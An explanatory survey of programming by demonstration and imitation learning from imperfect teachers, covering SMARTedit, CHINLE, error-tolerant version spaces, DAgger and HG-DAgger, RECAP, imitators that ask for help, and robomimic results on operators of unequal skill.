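Converting an array of numbers from one format to another took 19 rounds. Two candidate programs gave the same results until the nineteenth number, which was split across two lines, and SMARTedit ranked the wrong one higher. Three rounds would have been enough if the user had demonstrated that number earlier. Like Pygmalion, SMARTedit relied on the user to choose good examples.

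We can learn little about imperfect teachers from these results, because one of SMARTedit's designers gave all the demonstrations. The paper also states that the method assumes error-free examples.

The team then asked six computer science students to do seven tasks, first with SMARTedit and then by hand in the same editor. This order favoured the manual method because the students had already practised the tasks. The students had a five-minute introduction and one or two practice tasks.

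Four of the six students finished all of the first six tasks with SMARTedit, and the other two gave up only on the fifth. Most were benefiting from it by the fourth task. One said, "Four keys and nine mouse clicks. I like that!" The average time saved rose with the number of rounds in a task, and the novices broke even at about 15 rounds. Lau and Wolfman, who knew the system well, timed themselves on one task and broke even at five rounds.

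The seventh task needed a nested loop, and only one student completed it that way. Another avoided the nesting by going through the file twice. SMARTedit could not learn when to leave the inner loop, so the user had to watch for the right moment and tell it. The other students assumed SMARTedit would detect that moment itself.

Users complained mainly about mistakes. SMARTedit could not undo several steps, so a student who accepted a wrong guess could leave it with no candidate programs and have to train it again from scratch. This happened to willing, technically able users within an hour, though the paper doesn't report how often.

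SMARTedit also required more work from its users than Eager did, because they had to press a button before and after each round. Lau and colleagues tried a version that, like Eager, recorded all the time and looked for the repetition itself. It had to treat every action as a possible start of a new program, so the number of action spaces grew without limit, with the cube of the number of actions. They found this version less useful in practice.

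### CHINLE: letting the user find the mistake

Chen and Weld built CHINLE (2008) in response to this fragility, and it anticipates Lau's advice to make systems easy to correct. CHINLE takes a description of an application's interface, made up of ordinary buttons, menus and text boxes, and generates a programming-by-demonstration system for it. *Error-Tolerant Version Space Algebra* (Creswick and Novstrup, 2010) reports that CHINLE displays the sequence of demonstrations so that users can withdraw or correct a faulty one. *Towards the Integration of Programming by Demonstration and Programming by Instruction* (Fritz and Gil) adds that users can see the candidate procedures, discard single steps of what CHINLE has learned, and supply examples to support a particular candidate.

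In the shopping example, the user could spot the "4. " in front of "butter" and withdraw it. The six programs that fitted the first two items would then be available again, and she would not have to repeat those items.

This repair works only if the user can recognise the mistake when she sees it, and neither account reports results from testing this. A wrong number in a short list should be easy to spot, but a wrong menu choice that looked reasonable at the time should be much harder. Fritz and Gil also object that CHINLE limits the kinds of edit a user can make. For example, she cannot write the overall structure of the program herself.

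A system could help her find the mistake by leaving out one demonstration at a time. Without "4. butter", six programs fit the other two items. Without "1. apples" or "2. flour", the space stays empty, because no candidate produces "4. " on row 3 and the right number on either of the other rows. The faulty demonstration must therefore be the third. If there were only two demonstrations and they disagreed, leaving out either would make the space non-empty again, and the system would have to ask her which was wrong. Lau and colleagues mention a related method, by Norton and Hirsh, that keeps several version spaces, each based on a different reading of the data.

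### Error-tolerant spaces: accepting what is close enough

Some mistakes are too small for anyone to spot in a list. Creswick and Novstrup worked on software for redacting images. The user draws a rectangle over the part to hide, and the software learns to hide the same part of other images. Nobody can draw exactly the same rectangle twice by hand, and a difference of one pixel empties an ordinary version space.

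Their solution is to keep a candidate H if it is close to D, the demonstration the user drew. A function called *similar* checks whether d(D, H) < ε, where d is the distance between the two and ε is the largest error they expect. A second function, *filter*, processes the remaining candidates. It might take their average or the most cautious one, which in redaction means hiding more.

Suppose the tolerance is 2 pixels and we consider only the horizontal direction. The user draws a region that starts 10 pixels from the left edge and is 10 pixels wide. The system infers that she intended a start between 8 and 12 and a width between 8 and 12. On the next image she starts at 13 and draws a width of 11, which gives ranges of 11 to 15 and 9 to 13. The ranges overlap at a start of 11 to 12 and a width of 9 to 12. An ordinary version space for a region of fixed size and position would be empty after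 these two examples. If she had started at 15 the second time, the start ranges would not have overlapped, so the tolerant version space would be empty too.

The result depends on what the designers assume about the errors. The system applies its tolerance to the rectangle's start and width, so after the first rectangle, all the regions it considers possible lie between pixels 8 and 24 (the largest start, 12, plus the largest width, 12). If the tolerance applied to the left and right ends instead, the regions would lie between pixels 8 and 22.

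Tolerating mistakes makes the system learn more slowly. In a simulation with randomly generated regions and errors, Creswick and Novstrup's method needed an average of 13 examples to reach an acceptable error. Ordinary version spaces needed two, but those examples were perfect, and the spaces still emptied in over 90% of trials because of rounding when the software calculated sizes as a fraction of the image. Creswick and Novstrup call the simulation preliminary. They say that four or five examples usually sufficed in their own redaction tool, but this is based on their experience, not a controlled test with users.

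The method also has the odd property, which they acknowledge, of learning the exact position only from users who make the largest permitted errors. If the correct start is 10, a user who draws it perfectly a hundred times leaves the range at 8 to 12. A careless user who starts once at 8 and once at 12 gives ranges of 6 to 10 and 10 to 14, which overlap only at 10. The careful user's result is still within the tolerance, but her extra demonstrations don't narrow the range.

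### Treating a mismatch as a possible slip

A distance works for pixels, volume settings or times in a video, because these have an order, but it doesn't help when a user clicks the wrong menu item, such as "Mileage" instead of "Travel". For such mistakes, a system can lower the probability of a program that fails to match an action, without deleting the program.

Suppose the user numbers five rows and types 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The program "type the row number" matches four of the five actions, and "always type 4" matches two. An ordinary version space would delete both. Assume that 5% of actions are slips, that slips occur independently, and that every mismatch is equally likely.

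| Program | Actions matched | Probability of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Type the row number | 4 of 5 | 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.041 |
| Always type 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.95² × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00011 |

The recording is 361 times more probable under the first program. Each action that matches only one program changes the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and 19² = 361. If the designers had initially considered "always type 4" ten times more likely, the first program would still be about 36 times more likely after the recording.

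The calculation is probably too cautious, because a slip could produce many different wrong numbers and is unlikely to produce exactly the one a rival program predicts. If ten wrong numbers were equally likely, each mismatch would have a probability of 0.005 and the odds would be 36,100 to 1.

Lau and colleagues suggested giving mismatched programs a small probability, but SMARTedit itself gave them zero. Deleting programs keeps the space manageable, as do shortcuts such as storing only the longest and shortest search strings. A system that never deletes a program loses these savings, a problem the team left for future work. In the earlier paper, they had said that the difficulty of handling noisy data was a main reason few people used version spaces in practice.

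A system that tolerates slips can also mistake a rare exception for one. In the expense example, suppose the worker records 20 claims and deliberately sets one aside because its receipt is too old. "Submit every claim" matches 19 of the 20 decisions, and "submit unless the receipt is over 90 days old" matches all 20. The recording is 19 times as likely under the second program, which is the correct one. But there are many possible conditions, so a designer might well set the prior probability of having no condition at more than 19 times that of any particular condition. The system would then dismiss the most important thing she taught it as a slip. If she set aside a second claim for the same reason, the recording would be 361 times as likely under the correct program.

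### Mistakes in every demonstration

The calculation fails badly when the user makes the same mistake every time. Suppose she means to type "1. apples" but always forgets the space, and types "1.apples", "2.flour" and so on. The program she intended matches none of the five typing actions, which gives the recording a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. The program without the space matches all five and gives it a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The odds are about 2.5 million to 1 in favour of the program without the space, and after ten rounds they are about 6 trillion to 1.

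The calculation treats each missing space as an independent mistake, but they all come from one habit. A strict version space would keep the habit too, and so would Eager.

In some applications, the system should learn the repeated mistake. *Programming by Demonstration Framework applied to Procedural Math Problems* (Andersen, Gulwani and Popović, 2014) describes a system that learns pupils' arithmetic procedures, including faulty ones, from their worked examples. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and so gets 25 for 52 − 37. A teacher would want the software to identify that rule. But the recording is equally consistent with the pupil making mistakes while following a correct method, so the designers have to decide whether they are looking for a faulty method or a correct one.

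How much the repairs would help also depends on which mistakes people make. In *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, Lee (2017) studied inexperienced people online as they taught a system with input and output examples. He found 180 mistakes of seven types. In 92 cases, people left out a step. In 29, their examples were ambiguous, and in 28, the values were inconsistent or of a kind the system did not support. Only this last group looks much like the slips in the calculation above, and only partly. Lee's users gave examples instead of recording a performance, so the proportions may differ for SMARTedit. Still, allowing for a 5% slip rate would not supply a missing step or settle an ambiguity. Lee also tried messages that pointed out such mistakes and found no significant effect on how many people succeeded, though a high dropout rate weakens that result.

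### Programs the system cannot express

Every method so far assumes that the right program is in the space. SMARTedit had no conditional instructions, so it could not represent "number each item unless I have crossed it out". When the user skipped a crossed-out item, the space emptied just as it would after a typing error. Lau later observed that users had to start again in both cases. Starting again helps after a typing error, but if the language has no suitable program, even perfect demonstrations will empty the space.

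A system that tolerates slips can hide this problem. It would keep "number every item", treat the skipped items as slips, and offer the user a program that is wrong whenever the condition matters.

The obvious remedy is a richer language, but a richer language needs more examples. Lau and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory to show how many. To be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that any program left in the space is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, a system needs

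m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of programs it can express. For 1,000 programs, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, m is about 100. For a million programs it is about 170. The number grows slowly, but the students in the SMARTedit study did not want to demonstrate more than one or two rounds. SMARTedit managed with so few because its designers had guessed well about which programs people usually want, and the formula offers no guarantee for someone who wants an unusual one.

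Fritz and Gil propose letting the user write part of the program and demonstrate the rest. In their example, a user tells a tidying robot to put toys in the box and clothes in the closet, but doesn't say what to do with anything else. She then demonstrates putting a book on the shelf. The robot can consider whether everything else goes on the shelf or whether there are further conditions. Fritz and Gil describe their contribution as mainly theoretical and report no trial with users. Their method still relies on conditions the designer defines in advance. If those include "is a book" but not "belongs to the library", no number of demonstrations will teach the robot to leave library books by the door.

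## DAgger and imitators that ask for help

SMARTedit's user watched each guess and could reject it before it did harm. A cloned policy that steers a car has no such check, so one steering mistake can lead to compounding error. One remedy is to bring the teacher back while the learner is acting, so she can show it what to do in the situations it reaches.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has T steps and a bad step costs at most 1 point. A cloned policy has an error rate e, which means that it differs from the teacher in a fraction e of the situations the teacher met. Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as she did. Its chance of ever making a mistake is therefore at most the sum of its error rates over all the steps, or Te. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too, which costs at most T points.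 The expected extra cost is then at most

Te × T = T²e

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and note that the cost does grow this fast on some tasks.

If e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 points, which is every point in the task. For example, a policy that always gets the first step wrong but matches the teacher in the other 99 situations has an error rate of 1% and can lose all 100 points. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the policy has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰), and its expected loss is about 37 points.

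| What a mistake leads to, when e = 0.01 and T = 100 | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| The policy recovers at once | 1 |
| Each mistake spoils five steps | About 5 |
| The policy never recovers, and mistakes are equally likely at every step | About 37 |
| The policy never recovers, and all its mistakes are at the first step | 100 |

A policy whose mistakes are evenly spread and that never recovers from them loses only about half a point on a ten-step task. On a task ten times as long, it loses about 70 times as much.

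### Is the quadratic growth inevitable?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that it is not. The T²e bound describes the worst policy with a given error rate per step, whereas they study the policy that training actually finds after n demonstrations. For a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the extra cost is at most

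8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of policies the system can represent and R is the largest total reward the task can give. The number of steps appears only through R. If every step is worth up to 1 point, R equals T and the cost grows in proportion to T, not T². A system that can represent 1,000 policies and trains on 1,000 demonstrations would lose at most 8.5 points on a task of 100 steps and 85 on a task of 1,000, with 95% confidence.

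Their proof counts errors by whole runs instead of single steps. The teacher's run and the policy's run are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Cloning with the usual logarithmic objective keeps this chance low, because a policy that often disagrees with the teacher somewhere in a run also gives the teacher's recordings a low probability, which the objective penalizes.

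The result holds only if the system can represent the teacher's policy exactly, uses the logarithmic objective, and applies the same learned parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. The teacher must also be consistent. If her actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can again grow with T², although it grows more slowly when a single deviation never does much harm.

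Human teachers rarely meet the last condition. Foster and colleagues confirmed in a simulated walking task and an Atari game that longer tasks did not make cloning worse, but their demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a learner that can question the teacher as it goes has no general advantage over cloning. They accept that questioning may still help in practice, for instance when the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy.

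### DAgger: the learner acts and the teacher labels

Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The teacher does the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner does the task itself, and the system records the situations it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of these situations with the action she would have taken.
4. The system adds the new labels to all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
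5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that performs best in a separate test.

Optionally, the teacher chooses the actions part of the time in step 2, and her share shrinks each round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

The learner now trains on situations that it reaches itself, so its error rate e is measured in the conditions in which it will work. The bound on the extra points it loses becomes roughly uTe, where u is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always recover within five steps, u is 5, and the bound for e = 0.01 and T = 100 falls from 100 points to 5. But if a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

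Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner chose how to steer five times a second from a small version of the game's image. Each training round added about 1,000 labelled images from one lap.

With ordinary cloning, more laps by the human driver did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. An earlier method called SMILe, which mixes policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. After five rounds, the DAgger policy almost never fell, and after 15 it never did.

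The result is consistent with Foster and colleagues' later theorem. The learner in this experiment computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours, which is probably too simple to reproduce a human driver exactly, so the theorem does not guarantee that cloning would have worked.

A second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., gives an example of the missing data. The teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations did not show how to get past one from right beside it. A cloned policy that walked right up to an obstacle often got stuck there. DAgger's policy reached such places during training, the teacher labelled them, and the policy learned to get free. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

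### Labelling without control

The teacher in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any move. It could label thousands of situations without tiring or making a mistake. The job is much harder for a person. If the learner half completes a form and puts the amount in the wrong box, the office worker from the expense example must name the next click without having made the earlier ones, and she won't see what her click would have done.

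Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* why this is particularly awkward in a car. People steer by feeling how the car responds. Suppose the car drifts left while the learner is driving, and the teacher turns a disconnected wheel 5 degrees to the right. The car keeps drifting, so she turns the wheel to 10 degrees and then 15. The system records all three angles as correct steering, although 5 degrees might have been enough if the wheel had been connected.

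Sharing control does not solve the problem. If a weighted coin toss decides at every moment whether the teacher or the learner controls the car, the teacher's steering takes effect only some of the time, and the controls seem to respond late. Kelly and colleagues compare this with pilots, whose repeated overcorrections can make a plane oscillate.

People also act on their memory of what has just happened. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that even an expert may therefore respond differently to the same situation at different times. More labels can average out some of this variation, but not an overcorrection that every teacher makes.

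### HG-DAgger: letting the person take over

Kelly and colleagues addressed this by letting the teacher decide when to intervene. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner drives the car until the teacher thinks it is in an unsafe situation. She then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control when she is ready. The system records her actions only while she is driving, so she feels the effect of every action she demonstrates.

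The test task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every learner began by cloning 10,000 recorded actions, then trained for five more rounds with up to 2,000 new labels in each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the coin toss gave the learner control about half the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had spoiled the human labels, but they did not measure label quality directly.

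They also tried the three methods on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board.

| Method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The collision rates imply that the cloning and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. A difference of one collision over that distance could easily be luck, and Kelly and colleagues treat these results only as a reason for further testing.

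HG-DAgger also uses the interventions to estimate which situations the learner can't handle reliably. The learner consists of several neural networks, and HG-DAgger measures how much their outputs differ. It records this "doubt" each time the person takes over, and sets a threshold at the average for the last quarter of the interventions. In simulation, policies that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. Kelly and colleagues suggested that a finished system could use the threshold to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller, but they did not build such a system.

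The method depends on a person who watches constantly and reacts in time. Kelly and colleagues say it does not suit tasks where a person cannot quickly recognise danger. It also does not fix faults that the teacher tolerates. If she doesn't mind driving close to parked cars, she will never intervene, and the recordings will contain no correction.

### π∗0.6: combining corrections with practice

A robot could also learn from its own attempts, including those in which nobody intervenes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence did this with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. The training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's attempts and corrections by people who take over by remote control.

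After each attempt, the system receives a label of success or failure. A second model, the value function V, learns to predict how many steps remain before success. The scoring subtracts 1 point for each step and a large amount for a failure, so V is about −100 when success is 100 steps away. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with what V had predicted:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

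Suppose a robot folding a shirt is 100 steps from finishing, and ten steps later it is 70 steps away. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so it has done better than expected. If it instead fumbles the sleeve and ends up 105 steps away, the advantage is −10 − 105 + 100 = −15.

RECAP then trains the robot on all the data, good and bad, with each action labelled in text as "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is deployed, the system gives it the positive label, which steers it towards the kind of action that went well in the data. Poor attempts are still useful because they show the robot what the negative label means.

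This gives the learner some protection against inefficient teachers. If a computer assistant practised expense claims in the same way, and the site accepted claims with or without a PDF, the assistant could learn through its value function that converting the receipt to a PDF only adds steps.

RECAP gives less protection against bad corrections, because it labels every human correction as positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that they don't. Taking over disrupts the task, and even experts vary in quality and cannot improve subtle things such as overall speed. The team therefore uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot useful actions it would not have found alone, and relies on the robot's own practice for the remaining improvement.

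The full method more than doubled successful tasks per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The company ran these tests on its own system, and the main figures do not separate the effect of the corrections from that of practice. Other developers have started to adapt the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots for shops, also using a mixture of demonstrations, unassisted attempts and human corrections.

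RECAP learns much from failed attempts, so it suits tasks in which failures do little harm. For example, a robot that spills coffee can try again with another cup.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An imitator cannot always start again after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. If an imitator doing this job offends a client, its designers cannot restore the relationship and let it try again. Their imitator learns during a single run with no resets, and lets the teacher choose the action when it is uncertain what she would do.

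The imitator begins with a large set of possible models of the teacher, each with a prior probability. Whenever she acts, it raises the probability of the models that predicted her action well. At each step it considers only the most plausible models. Let Π_α(h) be this set after history h. A model belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models that are at least as plausible, itself included. A smaller α therefore admits more models. The imitator takes action a by itself with probability

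p(a | h) = min π(a | h), over all models π in Π_α(h)

and passes the decision to the teacher with the remaining probability

θ(h) = 1 − Σ p(a | h), over all actions a

Suppose the imitator has two plausible models of the expenses worker. One submits nearly every claim, and the other does the same unless the receipt is over 90 days old. For a recent receipt, both models give "submit" a probability of 0.95 and "set aside" 0.05. The minimum probabilities across the two models add up to 1, so the imitator acts without asking. For an old receipt, the first model gives the same probabilities, but the second reverses them. Both minimums are now 0.05 and add up to only 0.1, so the imitator asks the worker 90% of the time. Asking could catch the missing date check, as long as one of the plausible models includes the 90-day rule.

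### What the guarantee promises

Let w be the prior probability that the imitator gives to the teacher's true policy, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the imitator asks:

E[Σ θ(h_t)³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum over all future steps is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, though the questions may never stop completely. The teacher's true policy stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% if w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001.

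The most important result concerns rare events. Let B be anything that might happen in the first t steps, such as losing a client, and let P(B) be its probability if the teacher chose every action. Write s for the right-hand side of the limit on asking, and x for t²s/(27P(B)). The probability that B happens under the imitator, while the true policy stays in the plausible set, is at most

t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³

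This bound approaches zero as P(B) does, so an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike Horvitz's act-or-ask rule, the bound doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous events in advance or put a number on how bad they are.

The bound shrinks very slowly, however. Even in a favourable case, with two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the formula gives a probability below 1 only if the teacher's probability of causing the event is less than about 10⁻⁹²³⁰. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of caution works in principle, but it doesn't give a usable safety figure. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w disappointing and say they don't know whether it can be improved.

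Their toy experiment went much better than one would expect from the formula. It simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients based on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. A client left if the recommendations became clearly inconsistent with his tastes. In 20 runs of roughly 12,300 recommendations each, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, or 4% of the time, and no client left.

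The theorem's main assumption is that the true policy is one of the imitator's models, as the travel agent's was among the half-million. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. The designers must also set α well below w without knowing w. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true policy and then act confidently on wrong models.

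The theorem about rare events needs a further condition, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment must respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it, and the teacher must act the same way whether or not the imitator made the earlier choices. Kelly and colleagues' drivers are a reason to doubt the second part, because a person who suddenly receives control may behave differently from one who has been driving all along.

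### Why the imitator is no better than its teacher

The guarantee compares the imitator only with the teacher, not with the best way to do the task. If the teacher is a sales representative who offends one client in 50, offending a client is not a rare event, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the imitator to do it less often.

A teacher's habits also produce no disagreement between the models. After watching the office worker convert 50 receipts, all the plausible models will predict that she converts the next one, so the imitator will convert it without asking. The models' agreement shows that the imitator can predict what the teacher would do, but not that she is right.

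Asking her does not solve this problem either, because the answer comes from the same person. If she wrongly believes the limit on dinners is still £50, she will give the wrong answer every time the imitator asks about a £60 claim. The imitator will eventually stop asking and cut the claims itself.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

In more recent work, the agent does not need an explicit model of the teacher and instead asks for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Trial and error is useless here, because the agent cannot undo its first choice. It needs outside information, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask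 a mentor, who can show what she would do.

Their agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation. If she has, the agent goes ahead. If not, it asks her, copies her action and stores the example for later.

This works only if similar situations call for similar behaviour. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, and m(s) the mentor's choice in s. For some constant L, and for any two situations s and s′, Plaut and colleagues assume that

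|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

So if s′ is very similar to s, copying what the mentor did in s′ is almost as safe as asking her again.

An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They prove that their agent achieves this while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. They then extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, and show that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's without resets or prior knowledge of the environment. They believe this is the first such proof for an unlimited number of situations.

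The improvement can be very slow. If n numbers describe a situation and the run has T steps, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, an agent with n = 1 would ask on a tenth of its steps in a run of 10,000. With n = 10, the run would need 10²² steps to reach the same share. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so a practical system would need a much more compact description of its situation.

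It would also need a good measure of similarity, which can be hard to find. Two expense claims with receipts 89 and 91 days old look almost identical, but the finance department accepts one and refuses the other. After seeing the worker submit the first, an agent that compares dates by the number of days between them would probably submit the second without asking. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a good description would treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as dissimilar. That is true, but then the description's designer, or the data that shapes it, must already have supplied the rule that the agent was supposed to learn.

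The mentor in their model need not be optimal, but she always gives the same answer in the same situation. A real mentor might accidentally approve an old claim. The agent could then treat her answer as permission to submit similar claims, and would be less likely to ask again in the cases where a second answer would reveal the mistake.

Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can eventually do better than its mentor. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one, and the result covers only a limited number of situations and hypotheses. Under those conditions the mentor can be inefficient or inconsistent, because the agent can learn which of her safe actions works best. A worker who occasionally submits an invalid claim that nobody can withdraw would not meet the safety condition.

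## Robomimic: robot learning from operators of unequal skill

The methods in the previous section need a teacher who is available while the learner acts. Often, though, a learner has only old recordings from several people of unequal skill. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how much the operators' skill matters in this situation in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They released their recordings and code as robomimic.

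### The tasks, the operators and the learners

The operators controlled robot arms remotely. The five simulated tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drinks can from one bin to another (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square), passing a hammer from one robot arm to another (Transport), and assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it (Tool Hang). The study also included three of these tasks on a real arm, but only one operator performed each, so the comparison of skill uses only the simulated tasks.

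One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. For every task except Tool Hang, six operators also recorded 50 demonstrations each. Mandlekar and colleagues graded two of them as "better" (experienced), two as "okay" (adequate) and two as "worse" (inexperienced). The less skilled operators took longer to finish.

The study compared six learning methods. Plain behaviour cloning chooses actions based only on the current situation. Cloning with memory uses a recurrent neural network to include recent situations as well. Two more elaborate methods, HBC and IRIS, also model how behaviour unfolds over time. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning methods, which use labels of success to estimate which recorded actions lead to it, without any new trials.

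Each success rate below is the average of three training runs. During each run, Mandlekar and colleagues regularly tested the policy in 50 simulated attempts and counted only the best result. This makes every method look better than it would in practice, because nobody can test so many versions on a real robot. When they instead used the final version, or the one with the lowest error on recordings held back from training, performance was 10% to 100% lower.

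### One proficient operator against a mixed group

| Success rate (%) | Plain cloning, one proficient operator | Plain cloning, six mixed operators | Cloning with memory, one proficient operator | Cloning with memory, six mixed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Can | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Square | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Transport | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |

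On every task, success with the mixed group's 300 recordings was no higher than with the proficient operator's 200. The largest drop was 26 percentage points, for plain cloning on Square. For cloning with memory, the drop on that task was only 6 points.

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained policies on each skill group separately, with 100 demonstrations from two operators each time.

| Success rate (%) | Can, plain cloning | Can, with memory | Square, plain cloning | Square, with memory |
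|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse operators | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay operators | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better operators | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

On Can, memory nearly made up for the operators' lack of skill, but it did not on Square, which requires more precision. Each group had only two people, so one person's quirks could account for part of any difference between the groups.

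Memory may help because people also act on what has just happened. In the expense example, a policy with memory can learn to choose "Travel" after returning from the wrong form, instead of guessing each time it opens the menu. It may still copy the misclick, but it will also learn to correct it.

These results are from 2021, and robots have since learned much longer tasks, such as folding laundry and making espresso (π∗0.6). The comparison is still useful because it varies the operators' skill while keeping the task and the number of recordings fixed.

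### Worse actions, or different routes?

Demonstrations from six people can be harder to learn from than one person's, because some of the six may act badly or they may all act well but in different ways. Mandlekar and colleagues thought both probably contributed to the lower results, but comparing one operator with six cannot separate the two effects. Comparing the skill groups isolates skill better, because each group contains two people, though the two beginners may have differed from each other more than the two experts did.

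The second problem can ruin a policy even if every demonstration is perfect, as with the drivers whose average steering angle led straight into an obstacle. Trusting one operator more does not necessarily help. Suppose one operator moves the robot's hand past a post 4 cm to its left, another passes 4 cm to its right, and the system gives the second three times the weight of the first. If x is the hand's position relative to the post, with right as positive, the policy will choose the x that minimises

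(x + 4)² + 3(x − 4)² = 4x² − 16x + 64

The minimum is at x = 2, where the hand still hits a post with a radius of 3 cm.

A better remedy is a policy that can give high probability to several separate actions. With equal weights, it would give about half the probability to each side and little to the middle. It also needs a way to stick to its choice, or it might start left and then switch to the right. Memory can help here too, because the policy's recent movements show which route it has begun.

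Mandlekar and colleagues normally used policies of this kind. When they switched to policies that output a single action, performance on the mixed group's recordings fell significantly, by 58% of its previous level on one version of Transport, so averaging seems to matter a great deal. However, allowing several separate actions also protects against slips, because the policy can give an unusual action its own small probability without shifting its main choice. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the loss came from bad actions and how much from different routes.

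*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. In one simulated task, a robot had to push two blocks into two target zones, which it could do in several equally valid ways. Trained only on expert data, plain cloning with squared error succeeded 34.4% of the time, while a diffusion policy succeeded 83.6% of the time. A diffusion policy gradually turns random noise into an action, so it can settle on one of several good choices. It was not a stronger learner overall, because it did worse than plain cloning at inserting a peg (53.6% against 66.4%) and hammering a nail (79.2% against 96.0%).

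### Discarding the worse demonstrations

The simplest way to deal with poor teachers is to leave out their recordings. In robomimic, whether this helped depended on the learner. On the Square task, plain cloning had a success rate of 52.7% when trained on all 300 demonstrations and 58.7% when trained on only the 100 from the better operators. For cloning with memory, the same selection reduced the success rate from 78.0% to 66.0%.

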